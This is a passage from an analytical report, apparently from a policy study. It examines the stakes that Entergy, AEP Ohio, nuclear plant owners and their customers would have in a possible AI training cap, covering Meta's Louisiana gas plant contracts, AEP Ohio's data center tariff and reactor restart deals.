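The true figure for 2041 is probably higher than $1.6 billion. Entergy plans to open two of the plants in December 2028 and the third a year later, so they will be only about 12 years old when Meta's payments end, and about $1.9 billion would remain undepreciated. Arbaje reports that Entergy also raised its cost estimate for the first phase, which includes more than the three plants, from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion in May 2026. If all of that depreciates over 30 years, $2.2 billion would remain after 15 years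 of payments, or $2,000 per customer. In November, Hawkins (2026) reported in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* that one of the plants was over its original budget.

### Entergy's reply

Entergy (2026) answered its critics in a statement to a Louisiana newspaper, saying that Meta "covers its own costs, and then some". It claims $2.65 billion in benefits for other customers, about $2,400 each over the life of the two contracts. The benefits come mainly from Meta sharing costs that would exist without it, such as storm repairs. Meta's payments under the first contract should lower other customers' storm charges by about 10%, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana Breaks Ground on New, State-of-the-Art Generation Facilities*. Hand told the commission that the first project would change a typical monthly bill by "plus or minus one dollar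 or so".

The claim is plausible as long as Meta stays and uses as much power as it has forecast. Entergy estimates the benefit of the first contract at $650 million over 15 years. After that, $1.6 billion of the plants' cost would remain. Ignoring interest, customers would break even if the plants were still worth about $950 million to them, or 60% of the remaining cost. The plants could easily be worth that much if demand is growing, but perhaps not if Entergy has too many plants.

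The margin on the second contract is thinner. Entergy expects $30.4 billion in revenue and $28.5 billion in costs over 20 years, a benefit of $1.9 billion, which falls to $991 million if Meta does not renew. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Metapocalypse* (2026) points out that a 3.5% error in the projections would eliminate the smaller benefit. Arbaje notes that construction costs on the first phase have already risen by more than 3.5%. This comparison is a little unfair, because Meta's minimum charge includes the annual capital cost, so Meta would presumably pay for most of an overrun during the contract. Fuel prices and Meta's actual electricity use are bigger risks, and Entergy did not test how its result would change if either forecast was wrong.

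Entergy also argues that it will need the plants anyway. Hand said the first three could replace older ones that will be near retirement by 2041. In a plan presented in May 2023, well before Meta's announcement, the company projected a capacity shortage from 2027 onward, and it names liquefied natural gas, steel and chemicals as other sources of growth. It has also offered to buy an existing gas plant in Texas for $1.8 billion, although an analyst called that deal "increasingly in doubt" (Walton (2026), in *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant*). If Hyperion stopped growing, Entergy could use some of its new capacity instead of buying more.

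This argument is reasonable for three plants but weak for ten. The first phase alone would raise Entergy's electricity needs in Louisiana by roughly 30%, according to the Louisiana Energy Users Group, which represents about 28 industrial companies. On the same basis, a 5 GW campus would raise them by nearly 70%. Kunkel expects that if Entergy built that much for Meta and then lost Meta as a customer, it would have a large surplus, and its remaining customers would bear the risk that the extra power couldn't be sold.

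The argument is even weaker if Meta leaves because of a training cap. Amazon and the data center developer Hut 8 are also planning campuses in Louisiana, and a cap could shrink their plans at the same time as Meta's. Entergy would then be looking for industrial buyers while other utilities were also trying to sell surplus power.

Some of the objections come from groups with no obvious hostility to gas or big business. The Energy Users Group, which includes ExxonMobil, Shell and Dow, warned of "unprecedented risk" to existing customers. The Pelican Institute, which favors free markets and welcomes the data centers, asks who will pay for the last decade of the three southern plants (Pelican Institute's *Entergy’s New Mega-Deal*). Commissioner Davante Lewis, who cast the only vote against the first three plants, objected that Entergy had not sought bids and that he could not verify many of its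 predictions. His second objection has become stronger since then because the commission has refused to make Meta provide the figures.

### What Louisiana would lose if Hyperion stopped growing

Entergy's shareholders would lose future profits first. In April 2026 Entergy Corporation raised its four-year investment plan by $14 billion, to $57 billion, mainly to build gas plants for Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* (2026). Arbaje estimates that the projects now before the commission would earn shareholders $8 billion over 20 years. If a cap led Meta to cancel the expansion before construction, they would lose most of that money, even if a termination fee repaid what Entergy had spent.

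Shareholders would be safer once the plants were running, because the retained-generator clause could pass the unpaid cost to other customers, but regulators might still block that. After a South Carolina utility abandoned two unfinished nuclear reactors in 2017, the state's regulators barred it from recovering $1.96 billion because it had withheld important information. In the motion, Miller urges Louisiana to treat Entergy the same way if it hid what it knew about the Blue Owl deal. So far the commission has shown little interest, though two of its five members are due to leave office after this year's elections.

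Louisiana stands to lose more construction work than permanent jobs. Louisiana Economic Development expects the original campus to support 5,000 construction jobs and 500 permanent ones, and Meta says the expansion would raise the permanent total to 1,000. If growth stopped now, the state would lose about 500 future permanent jobs, several years of construction work, and much of the increase in investment from $10 billion to roughly $27 billion. The tax revenue at stake is harder to estimate because Meta is receiving $3.3 billion in tax breaks, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy. Those tax breaks equal $3.3 million per permanent job even if all 1,000 jobs are created.

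Without the second contract, Entergy's other customers would lose the $2 billion benefit that the company expects from it, about $90 a year each. Meta has also promised $120 million for a program that helps people pay their bills and $140 million to make vulnerable customers' homes more energy-efficient. But Entergy's other customers would avoid the risk of paying for seven plants left without a customer.

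This trade-off reverses once Entergy builds the plants. Households and factories that would benefit today from the commission rejecting the expansion would then depend on Meta's minimum charges to keep their bills down. IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026), a research institute's summary of a report by Kunkel, warns that customers will be liable if demand for AI falls short. If the commission approves the seven plants, some of Hyperion's current opponents could have a financial reason to resist a cap that might close the campus.

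## AEP Ohio's data center tariff and who pays for grid upgrades

AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP), sets its terms for large loads in a public tariff, whereas Entergy negotiated with Meta contract by contract and some of those terms remain secret. Since July 2025, new data centers requesting more than 25 MW have had to commit to paying for most of that capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use much less. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't sell power from its own plants, so the tariff mainly concerns grid costs.

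### Why AEP Ohio stopped connecting data centers

In March 2023, AEP Ohio stopped taking new requests from data centers in central Ohio, around Columbus. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) summarized the company's reasons in its July 2025 order, which Walmart (2025) filed as an exhibit in a Florida rate case. Central Ohio no longer had any power plants under the control of PJM, which runs the grid and power markets in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. The area imported its electricity over 765-kilovolt lines. Data centers had already signed agreements that would more than double the area's load by 2030, and by May 2024 more than 50 other customers had requested over 30,000 MW at about 90 sites. AEP Ohio's total peak demand has been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW in recent years, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*.

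AEP Ohio said the pause gave its planners time to study how these requests would affect the grid. It also wanted long commitments from customers before it spent money on new lines. In its application, the company told the commission that data centers often do less for the local economy than other commercial and industrial customers, and that some could easily move away.

Critics saw the pause as an abuse of monopoly power. In *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge*, a brief for the free-market Buckeye Institute, Prabhakar (2025) points out that AEP Ohio imposed the pause without the commission's prior approval. Developers who wanted to build in central Ohio had no other utility, so they had to wait for AEP Ohio's terms or go elsewhere.

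### The two settlements

AEP Ohio applied for the tariff in May 2024 and originally proposed a minimum billing demand of 90%. In October 2024, two groups filed rival settlements. One group consisted of AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart, the state's advocate for household customers, a group representing low-income customers, and the Ohio Energy Group, which represents large industrial companies. The other included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta's subsidiary Sidecat, a cryptocurrency association, several power suppliers and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association Energy Group.

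| | AEP Ohio's settlement | Technology companies' settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | New data center loads above 25 MW | Any new load above 50 MW at one site, if AEP Ohio proves a transmission shortage there |
| Highest minimum billing demand | 85% of contracted capacity | 85%, 80% or 75%, with lower minimums for longer contracts |
| Contract length | Up to 4 years to reach full load, plus 8 years | Up to 4 years to reach full load, plus 8, 10 or 12 years |
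| Fee for leaving early | 3 years of minimum charges | 1 year of minimum charges, or none on the longer contracts |
| Capacity a customer may pass on to another | 25% | 50% |

The technology companies accepted an 85% minimum for the shortest contract, so the two sides were closer on the minimum than the dispute suggests. They disagreed more about which customers the tariff should cover and how much a customer should pay to leave. *Quick Facts*, from the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents households, says the technology companies' plan would have shifted more costs onto residential bills.

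The manufacturers signed the settlement even though it would have applied to large factories too. It would have done so only where AEP Ohio could prove that the grid was short of capacity. AEP Ohio called the manufacturers' group just another ally of the data centers, but the commission dismissed that claim as speculation.

The commission adopted AEP Ohio's settlement on July 9, 2025. Minutes from PUCO (2025) record a 5–0 vote. In a press release from PUCO (2025), the chair, Jenifer French, said the order protected other customers while letting data centers "continue to thrive".

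### What a new data center has to promise

Under the current terms in AEP Ohio's September tariff book (AEP Ohio, 2026), a data center has up to four years to reach its full contracted capacity. It must contract for at least 50% of that capacity in the first year, 65% in the second, 80% in the third and 90% in the fourth. The contract then runs for eight more years.

Each month the customer pays for its actual peak demand or for the minimum, whichever is higher. The minimum starts at about 60% of contracted capacity for a 25 MW customer and reaches 85% at about 117 MW. A company can't avoid the minimum by splitting a project among subsidiaries, because AEP Ohio adds their new loads together.

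Customers also have to post collateral equal to half of their minimum charges for the whole contract, unless they have a credit rating of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. A customer that doesn't meet this test can instead use a guarantee from a parent company that does.

Customers also have obligations while the grid is under construction. According to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a guide for developers, a customer that cancels its project or delays it by more than 12 months must repay all the money spent on building for it. This obligation ends when the project is complete.

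### A 500 MW customer that falls to 100 MW

Suppose a developer contracts for 500 MW and takes the full four years to reach that load. It uses all 500 MW in year five. At the start of year six, a training cap takes effect and its demand falls to 100 MW.

The tariff calculates the minimum in kilowatts:

basic minimum = 57,500 + (500,000 − 75,000) = 482,500 kW

ceiling on the minimum = 500,000 × 85% = 425,000 kW

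The ceiling is lower, so AEP Ohio bills the customer for 425,000 kW every month, or 4.25 times what the customer uses. The tariff doesn't allow an early exit until the end of year nine, after five years at full capacity, and the exit fee is 36 months of minimum charges. The table totals what the customer owes in kilowatt-months (one kilowatt of billed demand for one month).

| | Calculation | Million kW-months |
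|---|---|---|
| Years six to nine | 425,000 × 48 | 20.4 |
| Exit fee at the end of year nine | 425,000 × 36 | 15.3 |
| Total | | 35.7 |

Staying until the end of year 12 costs the same, because 425,000 × 84 is also 35.7 million. The exit fee therefore gives the customer no discount and works like three years' notice. A customer that waits longer can pay more, since ending the contract after its initial term also takes three years' notice.

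The dollar cost depends mostly on the transmission rate. A customer of this size would probably connect directly to high-voltage lines, and the tariff's own fixed charges for that type of connection are only $26,800 a month. AEP Ohio applies a separate, larger charge for the transmission network to the same 425,000 kW. Each dollar per kilowatt in that monthly rate adds $425,000 to the monthly bill and $15.3 million to the exit fee.

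The minimum still doesn't cover the full cost. It excludes 75 MW of the capacity the customer ordered, and power lines last much longer than 12 years. If AEP spent $500 million on lines and substations for this customer and recovered the money evenly over 40 years (both figures are illustrative), $350 million would remain unrecovered after year 12. Other grid users would pay for it unless a new customer took over the capacity.

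A customer's bankruptcy would leave a bigger gap. Counting demand charges only, the minimum over the full 12 years is 55.3 million kW-months, and a customer with weak credit posts collateral worth half of that, 27.7 million. But AEP Ohio reduces the collateral by a year's minimum charges for every year the customer pays on time. By the start of year six, about 8 million is left to cover the 35.7 million in minimum charges still to come, and by the end of year seven there is none. AEP Ohio can ask for more collateral if the customer's finances get worse, but a company that has just lost its business may not have it. The tariff is therefore much safer with a customer like Microsoft than with a young company that rents out AI chips.

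### What the tariff leaves out

Entergy's customers could end up paying for idle gas plants. AEP Ohio's customers don't face this risk through the tariff, because Ohio lets customers choose who supplies their electricity and AEP Ohio only delivers it. If the data center in the example shrank, its supplier and the owners of power plants would have to find other buyers for their electricity.

AEP Ohio must arrange power for customers who don't choose a supplier, which it does through auctions. A data center that suddenly joined this default service could raise the price for everyone else on it. The 2025 settlement didn't solve this problem because AEP Ohio withdrew its proposal for a separate data center auction. In August 2026, PUCO addressed it by requiring data centers that want default service to give 180 days' notice and pay for a separate purchase of power. PUCO explained that this keeps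 the cost away from other default customers.

The tariff also doesn't charge each data center for all the lines it requires. The data center pays for equipment that serves only its own site and pays the standard rate for the shared network. If it needs unusually expensive additions to that network, other customers share the cost even when the data center runs at full load. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel cites an estimate that transmission upgrades cost US consumers about $4 billion in 2024.

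The tariff's biggest gap is probably the data centers that signed contracts before the new terms. They account for 12,219 MW of AEP Ohio's contracts, compared with 5,642 MW under the new terms. They must pay for at least 60% of their contracted capacity, so a 500 MW customer whose use fell to 100 MW would pay for 300 MW. (The law firm Vorys gives the minimum under the previous tariff as 65%.) These data centers also keep their original contract lengths and collateral terms. AEP Ohio's general tariff for businesses requires an initial contract of only one year, although the utility can require a longer one.

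A training cap would also raise the legal question of whether developers still owe the data center tariff's minimum charges. The tariff has no exception for changes in the law, and customers owe these charges "regardless of the customer choosing to curtail, reduce, suspend, or terminate service". A developer's lawyers might argue that a company obeying a treaty hasn't chosen to reduce or end its service. This argument seems weak if the cap still allows inference, because the developer could keep the site running, and stronger if the cap closes the site.

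### From 30 GW of requests to 5.6 GW of contracts

When the tariff took effect, developers in the central Ohio queue had 45 days to request and pay for a study of their project, according to a letter to customers from AEP Ohio (2025). Developers of projects totaling about 13,000 MW did so. AEP Ohio then gave them service plans and contracts, and they signed for only 5,642 MW. Each step eliminated about 57% of the remaining demand.

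AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects, as intended. This is very plausible for the first step, because the study fee is at most $100,000, which is negligible for a company that intends to build a data center costing billions of dollars. Many of the projects that dropped out were probably duplicates, with one developer asking several utilities for power, or attempts to reserve a place in the queue.

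The second step is harder to interpret because a developer with a real project could still have refused a 12-year commitment or found that the power would arrive too late. AEP told PJM in September 2025 that it didn't expect these loads to start until 2031.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association has a different explanation, which is that the 30 GW was inflated from the start. Its president, Ryan Augsburger, said that AEP had quoted the figure to the media but had never used it to plan the grid, and that the smaller total of signed contracts hadn't changed what AEP was telling PJM. He has a point. AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), a presentation to PJM, put the queue at 38 GW but included only the projects that had asked for a study:

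13.0 GW × 85% = 11.1 GW

The same presentation says AEP counts a new load only if the customer has signed an agreement, but none of these customers had. Developers eventually signed for 5,642 MW. Applying the 85% to that gives 4.8 GW, which is 6.3 GW less than AEP told PJM to expect. The manufacturers argue that such forecasts already raise household bills, because PJM buys power plant capacity years in advance to meet them.

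These two explanations are compatible. AEP Ohio had good reason to require financial commitments from developers, and the result suggests that it had trusted their requests too much. Other utilities might find the same about their own requests if they asked for similar commitments. A utility that cites its queue to oppose a training cap could therefore be overstating its losses several times over.

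Prabhakar raises a third possibility, that the tariff drives away real customers. Economists often recommend recovering fixed costs from the customers least likely to leave, and data centers can leave more easily than households. He argues that the 85% minimum pushes them to other states or to gas turbines on their own sites. Electricity from these turbines costs $67 to $112 per megawatt-hour, compared with $39 to $56 from a large gas plant, but a developer can have one running in 12 to 18 months, while a grid connection takes four or five years. The remaining customers then have to pay for a grid with fewer users.

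His argument is weaker than it looks. Following the pricing rule strictly would mean charging households more because they can't go elsewhere, which few regulators would accept. The technology companies themselves proposed an 85% minimum in Ohio, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed a settlement with an 80% minimum at AEP's Indiana subsidiary. Developers signed for 5,642 MW, more than half of AEP Ohio's recent peak demand, but nobody knows how many serious projects went to other places.

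The manufacturers' energy group appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court in November 2025. It argues that the tariff discriminates against one industry and that the commission accepted AEP Ohio's figures without evidence. The case was still pending in March 2026. If the court overturns the tariff, the terms of the newest contracts could be in doubt.

### Similar terms in other states

AEP Ohio's terms are now fairly typical. Researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group reviewed 55 large-load tariffs in 2026. They found a median minimum contract of 12 years among tariffs proposed since 2025, up from five years among older ones, according to the American Public Power Association. The minimum customer size covered by the tariffs ranges from 0.3 MW to 150 MW.

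Minimum contract lengths, minimum billing demand and collateral were already in more than two-thirds of tariffs before 2025, according to research reported by Utility Dive. Exit fees, payment for studies, limits on how long a customer may take to reach full load, and "hold harmless" clauses are less common but spreading. Hold harmless clauses make the customer cover any difference between what it has paid and what it cost to serve. Such a clause could close some of the gap in the 500 MW example, depending on how long it lasted.

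A customer may agree to a longer contract than a tariff's minimum term. Entergy Louisiana, for example, has a tariff with a five-year minimum, but its contracts with Meta's side run for 15 and 20 years.

The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company that covers parts of seven southeastern states, has also approved a new rate for data centers from October 2026. TVA will phase in the change of about 10% over three years (Smoky Mountain News, *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price*, 2026). In November, TVA announced a $1.7 billion data center deal under its new large-load tariff (DiGangi, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*, 2026).

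TVA has no shareholders, but it still has a large financial stake in data centers. Data center sales drove a $220 million increase in its net income, which reached $965 million in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 (DiGangi (2026), in *Data center power sales drive $220M increase in TVA's net income*). If those sales disappeared, TVA would have to cut spending, borrow more or charge its other customers more.

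The federal government also wants data centers to pay. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House to fund the power plants and grid upgrades their projects need. The pledge covers capacity they reserve but don't use, which a training cap could leave behind. But it is voluntary, and its signatories don't set electricity rates. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The White House's next AI energy pledge targets the utilities* that by July the White House was planning to ask utilities, data center operators and governors to make a similar promise.

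In September 2026, the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to make data centers of 100 MW or more pay for the grid upgrades they cause. The bill then went to the Senate. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* supports the principle but objects that a steel mill or chip factory of the same size would not be covered. Ohio's manufacturers also complained about rules for a single industry, but they were worried that similar rules would be applied to them next.

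Only three members voted against the bill, which suggests that hardly anyone in Congress wants to defend passing these costs on to households. How useful the bill would be after a training cap would depend on the details. For example, a rule that makes a data center pay for a new substation when it connects does little to cover a line that still has 28 years of payments left when the data center closes.

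### How strict terms change a utility's stake

Stricter contract terms make a utility less reliant on a data center staying in operation. The table shows the billed demand of a 500 MW customer whose actual demand falls to 100 MW during its contract.

| Terms | Billed demand | Share of full billing |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 100 MW | 20% |
| AEP Ohio's older contracts | 300 MW | 60% |
| AEP Ohio's tariff for new data centers | 425 MW | 85% |

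If a data center shut off its servers, a utility with no minimum charge would lose most of its income from that customer within a month, which gives it a strong reason to fight a cap. Under AEP Ohio's new tariff, the utility would lose 15% and have years to find another customer for the lines. Applying the 60% and 85% minimums to all of AEP Ohio's data center contracts gives about 12.1 GW out of 17.9 GW, so customers would still owe payment for roughly two-thirds of the contracted demand even if every server were off. This assumes that all the projects have opened, the contracts are still in force and the customers can pay.

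Other customers benefit from these terms at least as much as AEP's shareholders do. The settlement requires AEP Ohio to propose a way to give its retail customers the exit fees and any collateral it collects. Ohio households and factories therefore have less to fear from a data center closing than those in Louisiana, and less reason to side with the industry against a cap.

As with Entergy, minimum charges wouldn't protect shareholders' future profits. If a cap led developers to cancel the 5,642 MW before construction, AEP would never earn a return on the lines it had planned for them.

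Strict terms also give data center owners more to lose from a cap. The customer in the example must pay for 35.7 million kW-months whether or not it uses the power. Without those terms, it would have paid for only 8.4 million, to cover the 100 MW it still needs. The larger bill gives it another reason to switch the site to inference. Its lenders might also lobby against a cap harder than the utility would.

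## Nuclear restarts and new reactors financed by technology companies

Microsoft and Google have agreed to buy power from two closed nuclear reactors that their owners are preparing to restart. Microsoft will buy the output of Crane, the former Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, for 20 years, and Google will buy most of the output of Duane Arnold in Iowa for 25 years. Both reactors closed because they were no longer economical to run. The agreements are longer than the commitments under AEP Ohio's tariff, which requires data centers to pay for the grid for up to 12 years.

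A third closed reactor, Palisades in Michigan, is the closest to reopening. It will sell its power to electric cooperatives, which are utilities owned by their customers, so it is an example of a restart without a technology company. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* nevertheless counts all three reactors, which total 2.25 GW, as plants for AI.

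### Three closed reactors

| | Crane | Duane Arnold | Palisades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Constellation | NextEra Energy | Holtec International |
| Year closed | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
| Capacity | 835 MW | 615 MW | 805 MW |
| Buyers | Microsoft | Google and an Iowa cooperative | Cooperatives in Michigan and Indiana |
| Contract | 20 years | 25 years | Long-term |
| Cost of the restart | $1.6 billion | Probably at least $2.4 billion | Probably at least $1.9 billion |
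| Federal loan | $1 billion | Up to $1.9 billion | Up to $1.52 billion |
| Federal permission to operate | Pending | Pending | Granted in 2025 |
| Expected return | Second half of 2027 | Early 2029 | End of 2026 at the earliest |

The $1.6 billion for Crane comes from Constellation's *Request for Prospective, Limited Waiver* (2026), a filing with federal regulators. The other two costs are inferences. Federal law limits loans of this kind to 80% of a project's cost, so a $1.9 billion loan implies a project cost of about $2.4 billion if the owner borrows the maximum.

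Holtec took over the Palisades plant from Entergy in 2022 to dismantle it, but later decided to restart it. It began loading fuel at the end of August 2026 and stopped in September after a fuel assembly tilted out of position. Engineers had to build a special machine to retrieve it. By November 30 all 204 assemblies were in the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still has to test the safety systems, heat the reactor to operating temperature, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid. Combs (2026), in *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year*, reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright expected Holtec to complete these steps in 2026. Holtec gave no date in its November announcement, and a delay into 2027 would not be surprising.

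The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, has yet to give Crane and Duane Arnold permission to operate. The NRC found no significant environmental impact from restarting Crane, and Constellation says the work is ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Duane Arnold is further behind. Iowa's utilities commission issued the plant a certificate in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026), but the federal review continues.

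The Crane and Duane Arnold reactors closed with licenses that ran only to 2034. If Microsoft's contract starts when Crane does, it will last until about 2047, and Google's contract for Duane Arnold will last until about 2054. Both owners are therefore counting on license extensions that they do not yet have.

### Crane's grid connection

Constellation has brought the planned restart of Crane forward from 2028 to 2027, and PJM has approved a grid connection from that year. But RTO Insider reported that Constellation was concerned the grid could constrain the restarted plant for years.

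PJM had found that the grid could not safely carry all of Crane's power until other companies had finished hundreds of miles of high-voltage lines, some as far away as West Virginia. The last line is due in December 2030, and many are already years behind schedule. Until then, PJM would decide each year how much power Crane could deliver. Running a reactor below full power for long periods can cause vibration and wear, according to Utility Dive, so Constellation had good reason to avoid a partial connection.

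Constellation solved this by using grid access from another of its plants. It had planned to retire two oil and gas units at Eddystone, near Philadelphia, in May 2025, but the Energy Department ordered it to keep them available for emergencies and barred them from PJM's capacity market. This left Eddystone with 760 MW of capacity rights it could not use. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) let Constellation move those rights to Crane, over the objections of PJM's independent market monitor.

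These rights equal 91% of Crane's capacity, but the exchange may not be one for one, because the two plants are about 100 miles apart and affect the grid differently. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reported that FERC said only that the transfer could "potentially" allow full operation before the end of 2030. Nuclear News' *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart* (2026) reported that Crane could have restarted in 2027 even without the transfer. The plant may still have to wait for some of the new lines before it can sell everything it produces.

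### Why a restart needs a long contract

Constellation has to spend the $1.6 billion before Crane sells any electricity. This example assumes that it wants to recover the money over 20 years with an 8% return, and that fuel, wages and maintenance cost $35 per megawatt-hour. It also assumes that Crane runs at 93% of capacity, as Constellation's reactors did in the second quarter of 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026).

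yearly repayment = $1.6 billion × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) = $163 million

yearly output = 835 MW × 8,760 hours × 93% = 6.8 million MWh

repayment per MWh = $163 million ÷ 6.8 million = $24

Constellation would therefore need an average price of about $59 per megawatt-hour to justify the restart. Wholesale prices might well stay above that for 20 years, but Crane closed in 2019 because prices were low, and few lenders would rely on prices staying above $59. A power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a plant's electricity on agreed terms, removes most of this risk.

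Contracts like this also help reactors that never closed. Constellation has signed 20-year agreements with Google and Amazon that support almost 1.1 GW of nuclear expansions (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*).

### What the owner keeps if the buyer leaves

Once Constellation has spent the money, it can't recover it by closing the plant, so the decision to keep running depends only on whether the price of power covers running costs. The table shows what Crane would earn, under the assumptions above, if it had to sell at market prices.

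| Price per MWh | Left each year after running costs | Share of the yearly repayment |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | −$34 million | None |
| $45 | $68 million | 42% |
| $60 | $170 million | 104% |
| $75 | $272 million | 167% |

At a power price of $45, Constellation would lose money on the restart but still keep the reactor running. If Microsoft left after ten years, about $1.1 billion of the investment would remain unrecovered. Another ten years of sales at $45 would recover only about $460 million of that, in dollars of the year Microsoft left. Constellation would have to absorb the loss itself because it is an independent power producer.

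Under a training cap, Microsoft would probably lose money before Constellation did, because it has agreed to buy all of Crane's energy, capacity and clean energy attributes, which are certificates that a buyer can use to support claims about its emissions. The plant will send all its power to the public grid rather than directly to a data center, so Microsoft could resell what it didn't need. The cap would not by itself end the contract unless the contract has a clause on changes in the law, and the exit terms are confidential.

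Duane Arnold's history shows that a working reactor can be worth very little without its buyer. In 2018 the Iowa utility Alliant Energy, which was buying 70% of the plant's output, agreed to pay NextEra $110 million to end the contract five years early. NextEra decided to close the plant rather than sell its power on the market, and in August 2020 a storm damaged the cooling towers and brought the closure forward by a few months.

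The same thing could happen again, although the new contract is much longer. Iowa is "now dominated by wind energy", according to CUNY (2025), and a reactor has trouble competing when cheap wind power is abundant. Crane has the better location, because PJM failed to buy enough capacity to meet its reliability standard in its auction for 2027–28. However, data centers account for much of that shortage, so a slump in AI would also make it easier for PJM to manage without Crane.

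Google shares the risk in Iowa with the Central Iowa Power Cooperative, which will buy the rest of Duane Arnold's output on the same terms, according to NextEra Energy (2025). The cooperative serves homes, farms and businesses that would need electricity with or without AI. At Palisades, cooperatives are buying all the output with help from $1.3 billion in Agriculture Department funding, so weaker AI demand would affect the plant only indirectly, through lower power prices when the contracts end.

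### How binding the deals for new reactors are

Technology companies have announced far more capacity from new reactors than from restarts, but most of the announcements commit them to much less. It is useful to compare the deals by what the company would owe if it withdrew.

| Type of commitment | What the company owes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Firm purchase | Payment for power once the plant runs | Kairos's Hermes 2, with TVA as the buyer and Google's data centers as the users |
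| Prepayment or equity | Money up front, before there is any power | Amazon in X-energy; Meta with Oklo and for two TerraPower reactors |
| Option | Nothing unless it decides to buy | Meta's rights to power from six more TerraPower reactors |
| Memorandum | Talks or a study | Amazon and Dominion Energy in Virginia |

Google's deal with Kairos Power, a developer of molten salt-cooled reactors, combines two of these types. In October 2024 the companies announced a plan for 500 MW by 2035. The first plant, Hermes 2 in Tennessee, has a power purchase agreement to supply Google's data centers through TVA's grid, according to World Nuclear News' *Duane Arnold restart underpins NextEra Energy and Google collaboration*. The agreement covers only 50 MW, and the other 450 MW is closer to an option because each later plant needs its own contract. Even for Hermes 2, a buyer that pays only for delivered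 power does not help with construction cost overruns.

Amazon bought a stake in X-energy, a developer of gas-cooled reactors, by leading a $500 million investment round in October 2024. It also set a goal of 5 GW by 2039. X-energy keeps the money whatever happens to AI, but Amazon has not ordered the 5 GW. The project furthest along is a planned 320 MW plant in Washington State, where Amazon agreed to pay for early studies and has the right to buy the power. Amazon's memorandum with Dominion, also signed in October 2024, committed the two companies only to exploring a small reactor in Virginia.

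Meta announced its agreements with TerraPower and Oklo in January 2026. It will fund TerraPower, founded by Bill Gates, to develop two reactors with a combined 690 MW, which could deliver power from 2032. Meta also has rights to the energy from six more TerraPower reactors, or about 2.1 GW. Oklo plans a 1.2 GW campus in southern Ohio, and its agreement lets Meta pay in advance for electricity so that Oklo can buy fuel and start the first phase. Both developers are still unproven. The NRC rejected Oklo's first license application in 2022 because it lacked information, and the engineering company Bechtel stepped away from a TerraPower project in September 2026, according to a headline in World Nuclear News.

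On the terms announced by January 2026, these deals add up to about 9.5 GW:

5 GW (Amazon) + 4 GW (Meta) + 0.5 GW (Google) = 9.5 GW

The 50 MW from Hermes 2 is about 0.5% of the 9.5 GW. The companies are more serious than this percentage suggests, since Amazon and Meta have committed money to developers. But they could let most of the 9.5 GW lapse without breaking a contract to buy power. A power company would therefore be exaggerating if it cited the full 9.5 GW as the loss from a training cap.

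TVA's Clinch River project in Tennessee does not depend on a technology company. TVA applied in May 2025 for a permit to build a 300 MW reactor there, and the Energy Department has since awarded the project $400 million. A permit doesn't oblige TVA to build, and in November 2026 it had still not decided whether to. TVA's new data center contract strengthens the case for more capacity. If TVA built the reactor and the data centers left, its other customers would have to help pay for it.

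### Which projects would survive weaker AI demand

Palisades is the safest of these projects because Holtec has nearly finished the work and has no AI customer to lose. Crane is almost as safe. Its customer, Microsoft, is one of the world's most creditworthy companies, most of the restart should be complete by the time governments could negotiate a cap, and the plant could sell its electricity to other buyers in a region short of power. Duane Arnold would probably survive too, but NextEra has more than two years of spending ahead, and without Google the plant would have to sell into a weaker market.

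New reactors are much more vulnerable. They would open between 2030 and 2039, so they depend on growth in electricity demand that a training cap could prevent, rather than on data centers already running. If a buyer leaves before construction, the developer keeps a design and perhaps a permit, which earn nothing. Amazon and Meta would also have less reason to exercise their options if plants that had lost other customers offered cheaper power.

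In 2020, before the AI boom, the Energy Department chose the reactor developers TerraPower and X-energy for a program that shares the cost of demonstration reactors. TerraPower's first plant is in Wyoming, near a coal plant that is due to retire, and X-energy is working with the chemical company Dow on a plant in Texas. These first projects could continue without demand from AI, but the larger fleets that Amazon and Meta have talked about probably could not be built without it unless the first plants turned out to be much cheaper than most first-of-a-kind reactors.

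### Support from governments, workers and plant towns

The federal government has lent or offered to lend $4.4 billion for the three restarts. *NextEra secures $1.9B DOE loan for Duane Arnold nuclear restart* (Walton, 2026) credits the Trump administration with financing all three, although the Biden administration approved the Palisades loan in 2024. The loans give the government a direct interest in the plants earning enough to repay them. This interest seems too small to shape federal policy on AI, because Constellation and NextEra own many other plants and could probably repay even if a restart earned less than expected.

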